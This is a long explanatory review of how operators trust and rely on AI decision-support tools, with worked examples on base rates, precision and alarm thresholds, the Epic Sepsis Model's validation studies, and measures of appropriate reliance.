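# Operator trust in AI decision-support tools: technical performance and willingness to rely

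## What is the difference between a tool that performs well and a tool that people rely on?

An AI decision-support tool is software that gives a person a recommendation, prediction or warning, or carries out part of a task under the person's supervision. Examples include software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a system that keeps a car in its lane while the driver watches the road. Developers usually judge such tools by how often they are right, but a tool's usefulness also depends on the operator, the person who uses its output and makes or supervises the decision. Operators sometimes ignore a tool that works well and sometimes follow one that does not, a mismatch researchers were studying long before modern AI.

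*Trust in automation*, a widely cited 2004 review by Lee and See, describes one case of operators relying on automation too little and another of operators relying on it too much. In paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff studied in 1988, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Both systems were older automation rather than AI. Lee and See give no accuracy figures for either, so the claim that the mill operators should have used the controllers more is a judgement rather than a measurement.

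### Performance, trustworthiness and trust

Measured performance is how often a tool is right on test or field data, by a stated metric. One common metric is precision, the share of a tool's alarms or positive findings that are correct, which clinicians call the positive predictive value. If a tool raises 50 alarms and 10 are correct, its precision is 20 per cent. The name is misleading because "precision" means exactness in everyday speech, and reporting risk scores to more decimal places does not raise a tool's precision in this sense.

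Trustworthiness is broader than performance. It covers all the qualities that would justify trust in a tool, usually including good measured performance. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from how trustworthy people perceive it to be. Engineers can build a safe and reliable system, but they cannot program the impression people form of it, often from very little information. According to *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025), people who overestimate a system may become less vigilant, while those who underestimate it may disregard valid outputs.

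Trust belongs to the operator, not the tool. Lee and See define it as an attitude, a person's sense that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The other standard definition comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person expects the other party to do something important, and accepts the risk whether or not they can monitor or control that party.

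The definitions place trust at different points between belief and action. Lee and See use the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein's framework, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Suppose a radiologist uses software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. She believes the software finds most cancers, so she forms a favourable attitude towards it and intends to recall patients whose images it marks. Then she recalls a particular patient. Lee and See would call her attitude trust. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to her intention. The recall itself is not trust under either definition, and Mayer and colleagues explicitly distinguish the willingness to take a risk from the act of taking it.

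An operator relies on a tool when she acts on its output or leaves a task to it. Lee and See want to keep this behaviour, reliance, distinct from trust because it also depends on workload, awareness of the situation and the operator's confidence in her own skill. A researcher who calls the behaviour "trust" will wrongly attribute the effects of these other factors to trust.

Some philosophers object to using the word "trust" for AI systems. Mayer and colleagues wrote about parties whom the trusting person sees as acting with a will of their own, and on a common philosophical view genuine trust requires a trustee capable of good will or of responding to moral commitments. If so, people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues allow that this may be right, but reply that people nevertheless treat AI systems as social agents, which affects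 what people do. That reply seems sufficient for explaining behaviour, though it does not settle the philosophical question. Everett and colleagues also argue that trust in AI has a moral side as well as a performance side. A clinician might accept that a triage tool is accurate and still doubt it because she suspects that its purpose is to save the hospital money.

### How trust and reliance come apart

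A person can rely on something without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who cooperates with a coworker she does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for harming her. Her cooperation looks like trust to an onlooker, but the manager has removed most of her risk. They add that people may cooperate because they have no alternative.

Their subject was relations between people, but the reasoning carries over fairly easily to tools. If a hospital orders its nurses to act on every alert, even nurses who think the alerts are poor will rely on them. A radiologist with a long queue may accept the software's reading, whatever she thinks of it, because she has no time to check it. Counting accepted recommendations would not distinguish these people from users who trust the tool.

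People can also trust a tool without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, and cases where engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Everett and colleagues add that anxiety about new technology and a high perceived risk in using it can prevent reliance. Self-confidence can too, as when a surgeon thinks well of a tool but trusts her own judgment more. In *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) likewise conclude from Mayer and colleagues' distinction that users may keep relying on an AI system while their trust in it fluctuates, or withhold reliance although they view it favourably.

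The seven AI practitioners interviewed in *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) also distinguished trust from trustworthiness and from behaviour such as reliance. The sample was small and recruited through contacts and announcements, but it suggests that the distinction is not confined to academic research. The distinction matters for method because a questionnaire about trust and a record of what operators did may give different results for the same tool.

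### Misuse, disuse and the biases behind them

The usual terms for the ways reliance goes wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse means relying on automation too much, which can lead operators to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. The term doesn't imply bad intent here, though in current AI policy "misuse" generally means using a system for a harmful purpose. Disuse means neglecting or underusing automation.

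Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which they say often arise because designers trade false alarms against missed cases without considering the base rate, or how common the condition is among the cases the tool processes. An operator who ignores the alarms may therefore be reacting sensibly to a badly set threshold. Their remaining category, abuse, covers designers who automate a function, and managers who install the result, without due regard for how it affects the people who must work with it. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, and the operator may then be blamed for a problem that the design caused.

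For single decisions, over-reliance means following a tool when it is wrong, or leaving it tasks that it cannot do. Under-reliance means rejecting its output when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and not when it is wrong. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance also comes in degrees. For example, a driver may let the car steer but keep a foot over the brake.

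These terms describe what happened, whereas automation bias and algorithm aversion are proposed explanations of why it happened. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe automation bias as a tendency to favour automated recommendations over one's own judgement, even when more accurate information contradicts them. It shows up as errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it against other sources, as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose the software proposed. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the tool gave no warning, as when a radiologist misses a visible tumour that the software did not mark. Researchers disagree about whether automation complacency, which is reduced attention to a system that seems reliable, is a separate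 phenomenon from automation bias. Romeo and Conti treat the two as one for simplicity.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person. A doctor who ignores a correct alert because she is busy, or because the last thirty alerts were false, under-relies on the tool, but she may have no aversion to algorithms, since she might also ignore a colleague with the same record. Researchers therefore need to include a human adviser for comparison in experiments on aversion, and they cannot identify it from a hospital's log of ignored alerts alone.

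### Calibrated trust

Since both too much and too little reliance do harm, most researchers in the field aim for calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what the tool can do, rather than as much trust as possible. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also describe two finer properties of trust. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability, and it is poor when a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular parts or functions of a system. A driver with high functional specificity might trust her car to keep its distance on a motorway but not to read a temporary speed limit.

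The idea of calibration goes back to research on process control, in which operators supervise the automatic controllers that run industrial plants. Lee and See cite a 1987 paper by Bonnie Muir for the idea. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) credit the same paper with the view that trust begins with an accurate mental model, which lets the operator understand and predict what the system will do. Zuboff's paper mills are also examples of process control. Researchers later asked the same questions about cars and clinical software.

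Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance are different, although Romeo and Conti use the terms as equivalents. Suppose a tool is right in 90 cases out of 100 and gives no sign of which 10 it got wrong. An operator who believes this and follows the tool every time has well-calibrated trust in the tool as a whole, but she over-relies on it in those 10 cases. To do better, she needs information about each case, either from the tool or from her own examination.

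### Why willingness to rely depends on the situation

An operator's willingness to rely on a tool depends on who is deciding, about what, and under which conditions, so a developer cannot measure it once and report it alongside the tool's accuracy. Researchers sometimes call this willingness situated. *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015), a review that provides the most common framework for describing this, divides trust into dispositional, situational and learned layers.

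Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, describe three layers of trust in driving automation. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which exists before any contact with the system and varies with factors such as age, culture and personality. Situational trust is trust at a particular moment and in a particular setting, and it depends on the manoeuvre, the weather, the light, the road conditions, the car's behaviour and the driver's confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience. Some of it forms before the first drive, from the owner's manual, the news or friends, and the rest builds up during use.

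A driver who has used the same lane-keeping system for a year might switch it off when it starts to snow. Her disposition and her record with the system are the same as before, but the situation has changed. She may be right to switch it off, because the system's accuracy over the whole year is weak evidence of how well it works in snow. Walker and colleagues would similarly measure a driver's experience by the range of situations she has met rather than by kilometres driven, so someone with 20,000 kilometres on dry motorways would still be a beginner in a snowstorm.

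Walker and colleagues object that Hoff and Bashir do not clearly separate situational from learned trust, because drivers learn in particular situations. As a result, they argue, researchers use the terms in conflicting ways. They propose a simpler division between the expectations people bring to a system and the calibration that follows once they use it. Hoff and Bashir's terms are still commonly used, however, and they are good enough to explain why staff on one ward may accept a tool that staff on the next neglect.

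Vereschak and colleagues, who also interviewed seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions, found that interviewees' trust in a system depended more on the people around it than on its features.

### Operators who must answer for the decision

The operators of most concern here are clinicians who consult a tool before deciding about a patient, drivers who supervise a car that steers and controls its own speed, and safety drivers, whom companies employ to monitor automated vehicles during testing. They all face accountability, which is the expectation that one may have to explain and justify a decision to others who can impose consequences, such as colleagues, an employer, a patient or a court. Liability, meaning legal responsibility for harm, is narrower, since a doctor's department can question her about a decision for which no court would hold her liable.

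Accountability matters to trust because both definitions of trust depend on vulnerability. A tool's error can injure the patient, who usually never uses the tool, and it can also damage the clinician's professional standing. Vereschak and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that experts such as doctors may be especially sensitive to challenges to their professional knowledge, identity and reputation. An operator therefore has to consider both whether the tool is likely to be right and how an error would affect her own standing.

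A clinician may have to justify her decision whether she follows the tool or overrides it. If she follows it and the patient comes to harm, someone may ask why she let software overrule her judgement. If she overrides it and the tool was right, someone may ask why she ignored a warning that is now on file. Accuracy tests do not measure how she would answer either question, or how much she fears having to.

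## What does a tool's measured accuracy tell the operator about one case?

An operator who sees an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be correct. Developers usually publish how well the tool sorted a large set of test cases instead. She can use those results to work out how likely the alarm is to be correct, but only if she also knows how common the condition is among her own patients.

### Sensitivity, specificity, precision and calibration

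Suppose a tool screens patients for a disease and either raises an alarm or stays silent. A sick patient is a true positive (TP) if the tool raises an alarm and a false negative (FN) if it stays silent. A healthy patient is a false positive (FP) if the tool raises an alarm and a true negative (TN) if it stays silent. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of sick patients for whom the tool raises an alarm. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
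- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy patients for whom the tool stays silent.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because both have true positives as the numerator. But sensitivity is the proportion of sick patients who set off the alarm, and the operator does not yet know whether her patient is sick. She knows only that the alarm went off, so she needs precision, the proportion of alarms that are correct.

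Many tools also give a probability with each output. A tool is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often the condition occurs, so that among patients with a stated risk of 30 per cent, 30 in 100 have the disease. In symbols, P(disease | stated risk = p) = p for every p. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort cases into bins by stated risk, then average the gaps between the stated risk and the share of patients who have the disease, weighting each bin by its size: calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) × |observed share_k − stated risk_k|, where n_k is the number of cases in bin k and N is the total. Good calibration is not enough by itself, because a tool that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart.

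### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a tool with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity screens 1,000 patients, of whom 2 per cent have the disease. It catches 18 of the 20 sick patients, but also raises an alarm for 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 18 of the 116 alarms are correct, a precision of about 16 per cent. On a ward where 20 per cent of patients have the disease, the same tool's precision is about 69 per cent.

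| Per 1,000 patients | Base rate 2% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 20 | 200 |
| True alarms | 18 | 180 |
| False alarms | 98 | 80 |
| Precision | 16% | 69% |
| Sick patients among those with no alarm | 2 of 884 (0.2%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |
| All patients sorted correctly | 90% | 90% |

If b is the base rate, then precision = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)). A quicker way to work this out mentally is to multiply the odds of disease before the alarm by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). That ratio is 9 for this tool, so odds of 2 to 98 become 18 to 98 after an alarm.

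The last row of the table shows why overall accuracy is a poor guide to a single case. It is 90 per cent on both wards, although an alarm is much more likely to be correct on one than on the other. A tool that never raised an alarm would be 98 per cent accurate on the first ward but would miss every patient it was meant to detect.

Leaving out the base rate can also make test figures look less informative than they are. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes a pneumonia classifier with 95 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and argues that these figures cannot settle whether a positive result is right for a particular patient. The paper accepts that a model can give a patient-specific probability, and it is correct that a model cannot give certainty. But combined with a base rate, the two figures also give a probability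 that a positive result is right, which is about 33 per cent if 5 per cent of the patients have pneumonia and about 80 per cent if 30 per cent do. Clinicians routinely treat patients without certainty, so they need to know whether the probability is high enough to act on.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Let p be the precision of the alarm. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true alarm rather than ignoring it, and C the cost of acting on a false one, in the same units. An operator who acts gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average she gains pB − (1 − p)C. That is positive when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

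p > C / (C + B).

If finding a case does nine times as much good as a wasted check does harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. She should then act on alarms whose precision is 16 per cent, even though more than five in six of them are false. If finding a case does only four times as much good, the threshold is 20 per cent, and she should ignore the alarms on the first ward and act on those on the second.

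Whether to act on an alarm also depends on the action. Checking on a patient takes a few minutes, but unnecessary antibiotics can do harm, so starting treatment requires stronger evidence than a check does. A nurse might sensibly check every patient with an alarm and start treating very few of them.

The rule treats each alarm separately, but a nurse who answers 98 false alarms has less time for everyone else, so C grows with the number of false alarms. B is close to zero if the doctor has already recognised the disease and started treatment, so even an alarm that is never false may not be worth answering then.

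### False alarms and silence

Designers often accept many false alarms on purpose. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, describe a "fail-safe approach" in which designers set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, report the same choice in software for detecting underwater mines in sonar images.

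The drawback of this approach is disuse, which Parasuraman and Riley blamed on false alarms and Wiczorek and Meyer call the cry-wolf phenomenon. Staff may therefore catch fewer cases with a more sensitive tool. Staff who answer half the alarms from a tool with 90 per cent sensitivity catch 45 per cent of cases, while staff who answer nine in ten alarms from a tool with 70 per cent sensitivity catch 63 per cent.

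The evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less responsive to collision warnings, and others in which drivers responded about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In the paper's second experiment, which included false alarms, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings.

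Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "compliance" for responding to an alarm and "reliance" for assuming all is well when there is no alarm. The usual sense of "reliance" covers both.

Precision matters for compliance, but for reliance in the narrow sense the operator needs the negative predictive value, TN / (TN + FN), which is the share of silences that are correct. When a designer lowers the alarm threshold, precision usually falls and the negative predictive value usually rises. An operator may therefore have good reason to ignore many of a tool's alarms and still rely on its silence. In the example with a 2 per cent base rate, silence lowers a patient's risk from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Relying too much on silence is risky, though, because complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, according to research that *Automation-Induced Complacency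 Potential* cites.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much these figures can change outside the developer's tests. It predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate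 than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case.

The absence of an alert was also weak evidence that a patient did not have sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) note in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that sensitivity was only 33 per cent, and *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the specificity as 83 per cent. These figures imply that a patient with no alert still had a risk of about 5.7 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for patients in general.

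Epic and the Michigan team disagreed partly about what to count as a success. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the university that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined onset differently. For a doctor deciding whether to answer an alert, the Michigan definition is more useful, because an alert about a patient she is already treating has almost no benefit.

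In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version beat the first at every site and on every measure. At thresholds that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, its precision was 13 to 26 per cent, against 7 to 14 per cent for the first. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

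| Health system | Base rate | AUC | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

(Base rates are those after exclusions, and the threshold at each site is the one that caught 60 per cent of cases.)

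The model was best at ranking patients by risk at MetroHealth, yet its alerts there were correct less often than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The alert threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases ranged from a score of 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a score of 30 did not mean the same thing at every hospital. These differences remained even though all four health systems had already retrained the model on local data.

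These results may somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. The study counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert could have prompted the orders that made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that sepsis rates at the four sites did not change when the new model was introduced.

Two other teams avoided the problem by running the model silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covers 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. About 68 per cent of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3 per cent of those visits involved sepsis. The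 overall AUC therefore depends heavily on how well the model separates very ill people from people who went home, which is easier than distinguishing between patients on a ward.

Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 per cent risk. After they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, the average calibration error was 0.05, or 5 percentage points, which is larger than the base rate of 2.9 per cent.

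The base-rate formula can mislead when its sensitivity and specificity were measured in a different group of patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Tufts hospitals near Boston, reports results by age for the version of the model without local retraining. Sepsis occurred in 7.0 per cent of patients over 69 and 0.7 per cent of those under 34. Precision was nevertheless lower in the older group, at 13.7 against 22.9 per cent, because specificity was 67.8 per cent in that group and 99.2 per cent in the younger one. Had sensitivity and specificity been the same in both groups, precision would have been much higher in the older one. Older patients without sepsis are presumably more likely to have other illnesses that resemble it.

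Precision also depends on whether it is measured per hospital stay or per hour. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues counted each hospital stay once, precision was 14.5 per cent, or six false alerts for each true one. When they assessed predictions hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, precision was about 4 per cent, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences. Muting alerts for eight hours after each alarm, a common way to reduce the alert burden, lowered the AUC in this analysis from 0.62 to 0.53. The team attributes the drop to early false alarms, which can silence later alerts that would have been useful.

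Clinicians did adopt TREWS, a different sepsis tool studied in later work, so the earlier evidence does not show that they will reject every such tool.

### Information about similar cases

A developer can narrow the group of cases behind a performance figure until it resembles the case at hand. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested whether this helps. They recruited 272 people online and asked them to judge whether individuals in an American census survey earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone. The other four received suggestions from a model that was right 80 per cent of the time:

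- One group saw only the suggestion.
- Another also learned at the start that the model was 80 per cent accurate.
- Another saw the model's confidence in each suggestion.
- The last saw the overall figure together with the model's accuracy for similar individuals.

The researchers produced the similar-case figure by training a decision tree on the model's mistakes. The tree sorted individuals into groups that differed in how often the model was right. Each participant judged 40 individuals. The model was wrong for eight of them, and for four of those eight, the confidence and similar-case figures were misleadingly high.

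People working alone got 78.0 per cent of answers right. The score was 79.0 per cent with only the tool's suggestion and 79.6 per cent with the suggestion and the tool's overall accuracy, but neither was a significant improvement. The score was 82.5 per cent with the suggestion and the tool's confidence, and 81.5 per cent with the suggestion and the tool's accuracy on similar cases. Both were significantly better than working alone, by about two correct answers in 40.

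*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) helps explain the pattern. It compares a person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but chooses the cases where following it helps most. An overall accuracy figure can correct how often people follow a tool, but it doesn't help them choose the cases. In the income experiment, people who knew the overall figure followed the model more often than those who saw only its suggestions. The estimated increase was similar whether the model was right or wrong, though it was not statistically significant for wrong suggestions. Confidence and similar-case figures made people more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones that came with a low figure.

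The figures also made people more likely to follow the confident errors. Compared with the group that saw only suggestions, the odds of doing so were about 2.8 times as high in the group shown confidence figures and 1.9 times as high in the group shown similar-case figures. The difference between these last two groups was not significant.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) has since presented the experiment as a lesson for physicians. According to its abstract, information about similar cases is what helped, and it was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support the second claim, except perhaps when similar-case information is compared with confidence scores. Overall, confidence scores improved decisions at least as much as similar-case information did.

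The result also calls for caution because the researchers collected the unaided group separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to work alone. The gap between the similar-case and overall-accuracy groups was 1.9 percentage points, about the size of its standard error. The participants were members of the public who judged incomes and got feedback after every answer, which doctors rarely get. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a separate experiment, found no significant gain in accuracy from showing predicted probabilities. It is reasonable to conclude that an overall accuracy figure is not enough for deciding individual cases, but the income experiment doesn't establish that similar-case figures are the best replacement.

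### Which doubts about an accurate tool are sound?

A doctor who complains that most of a tool's alarms are false may be right, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent. But she is justified in ignoring the alarms only if their precision, the share that are true, is below C / (C + B).

She has good reason to doubt that published figures apply to her ward, given how much the sepsis model's performance varied between hospitals that had each retrained it. But her own experience is a weak substitute for a local test. If 10 of the 50 alarms she has seen were correct, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent. Her impression of the tool's sensitivity is even less reliable, because she may never learn of the cases it missed.

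The operator may have information about the patient that the tool lacks. Suppose a nurse has just spoken to a patient and puts the risk at 0.5 per cent rather than the ward's 2 per cent. An alarm from the tool in the worked example then raises her estimate to about 4 per cent rather than 16, and she might reasonably keep that estimate. Her lower starting figure is justified only if her observation is new information. If she is reassured by a normal temperature that the tool has already taken into account, she is counting the same evidence twice.

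A run of false alarms is weaker evidence that something is wrong than it feels. At 16 per cent precision, ten alarms in a row will all be false about 19 per cent of the time, even if the tool is working as its developer described. At 69 per cent precision, the same run would happen less than once in 100,000 times, and the operator should suspect a fault or a change in her patients.

Operators are right to prefer their own judgement only if it is better than the tool's on the cases they face, and people are not always good at telling whether it is. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort faulty products from intact ones with the help of an aid. For half of them, the aid's cues were right 90 per cent of the time, making it better at the task than they were. These students trusted the aid only about as much as their own work, and followed it less than they should have. Those who learned after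 each decision whether they had been right used the aid more and performed better.

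## How are trust and reliance measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers measure trust by asking people about it, and reliance by recording what people do with a tool's advice. When they collect both from the same people, the two are usually related, but weakly. Measures of reliance can also conflict, mainly because they differ in how they treat an operator who would have given the tool's answer anyway.

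### Trust questionnaires

In a trust questionnaire, people rate a list of statements, usually from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used one in 2000, with 12 statements about an automated system, each rated from 1 to 7. Some statements express trust and others suspicion, so researchers reverse the suspicion ratings before combining them all into a score.

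Other questionnaires are much shorter. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) lists three statements, adapted from earlier work, about whether the assistant deserves trust, whether it feels good to rely on it, and whether the user can believe its information. Averaging the answers combines three slightly different things into one number.

Researchers usually check that people answer the statements in a trust questionnaire consistently. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) gave dermatologists five statements, such as "I believe in the system", and report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.9. Alpha rises towards 1 as answers to the different statements become more strongly correlated. A high alpha means that the statements measure something in common, but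 it is not evidence that the score predicts what a dermatologist will do with the advice.

Scores from different experiments are also hard to compare, because researchers adapt the questionnaires. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) used the Human-Computer Trust questionnaire but left out its sections on understanding the system and on personal attachment to it, along with three other statements. These cuts were sensible because participants used a simple tool for about 15 minutes, but the resulting score covers less than the full questionnaire would.

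### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the tool's advice. But an operator may have reached the same answer without the tool. To check for this, researchers use a two-step design, also known as a judge-advisor system, in which people answer before seeing the advice and again afterwards.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw an AI system's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally, they predicted again and rated their confidence again.

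With two answers per case, researchers can calculate a switch rate, usually the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the tool's answer. Some papers divide by all cases instead, which gives a much lower figure for the same behaviour.

For answers on a numerical scale, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

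Suppose a dermatologist rates a mole 30 on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The tool rates it 80, and she revises her rating to 45. She has moved 15 of the 50 points between her first rating and the tool's, so the weight of advice is 0.3. If her first rating had been 78, only 2 points from the tool's, a small revision could have produced a very large ratio, which is why Küper and colleagues capped the values at −1 and 1. For yes-or-no answers, the measure gives no more information than the switch rate, since it is 1 if she switches, 0 if she does not, and undefined if she agreed from the start.

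The two-step design may change how people respond to advice, because it asks them for an answer first. Spillner and colleagues tested this online with 298 people, who imagined working in a university's student support office. Each participant saw data on 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system also made a prediction for each student, and four of its predictions were wrong. About half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the others had to give their own answer first.

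The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high in the two-step group, although the researchers had expected that answering first might make people more critical. Earlier experiments they cite found the opposite, including one in which veterinary radiologists agreed with a tool less often after committing to their own reading. The effect therefore seems to depend on the task or the participants. Reliance measured in a two-step experiment may not carry over to a ward where doctors see the tool's output before forming a view.

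### Two ratios and 100 cases

Neither the switch rate nor the weight of advice takes account of whether the advice was correct. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that do:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the operator starts wrong and the tool is right, the share in which she switches to the correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the operator starts right and the tool is wrong, the share in which she keeps her answer.

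Suppose an operator and a tool judge 100 yes-or-no cases. Both are right in 78, only the tool is right in 12, only the operator is right in 7, and both are wrong in 3. The operator alone would get 85 right and the tool alone 90. They disagree in 19 cases. The table is based on the assumption that the operator never changes an answer when the tool agrees with her.

| What the operator does | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Agreement rate | Switch rate | Correct |
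|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 100% | 81% | 0% | 85 |
| Always defers to the tool | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| Switches in 6 of the 12, holds firm in 6 of the 7 | 50% | 86% | 88% | 37% | 90 |
| Switches in all 12, holds firm in all 7 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 63% | 97 |
| Switches in 5 of the 12, holds firm in none of the 7 | 42% | 0% | 93% | 63% | 83 |

An operator who always defers to the tool and one who judges each disagreement individually can both end up with 90 correct answers. If the tool got worse, the first would repeat every new error, while the second would catch some of them. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023) warns that researchers often confuse reliance with decision quality, and the two rows with 90 correct answers show why that is a mistake.

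Agreement and switch rates can be just as misleading. The last two operators in the table have the same agreement and switch rates, but one gets 97 cases right and the other gets 83, fewer than she would have got right alone. Even an operator who perfectly distinguishes good advice from bad does not get all 100 right, because nothing alerts her to the three cases in which she and the tool make the same mistake.

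The two ratios determine the final score:

correct answers = 78 + 12 × (relative AI reliance) + 7 × (relative self-reliance)

The last two terms must total more than 12 for her to do better than the tool. If she accepts only half of the correct advice, she must resist all seven wrong recommendations, and even then she gets only 91.

The two ratios have to be read together, because a high score for self-reliance may reflect stubbornness. An operator who changed her mind in a random 30 per cent of disagreements would score about 30 per cent on the first ratio and 70 per cent on the second, although she could not tell good advice from bad. The ratios are evidence that an operator is distinguishing correct advice from wrong advice only when they add up to more than 100 per cent.

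### What counts as appropriate reliance

Researchers have not agreed on one way to measure trust and reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions and found three views of it.

In ten of the experiments, researchers took what the review calls the traditional view and measured over-reliance and under-reliance by comparing the final decision with the advice, whatever the person thought at first. In another ten, they used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which the review calls the appropriateness view, and left out cases where the operator and the tool agreed from the start. In the remaining two, they took the dominance view and looked at all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer to judge whether the tool's influence helped or harmed.

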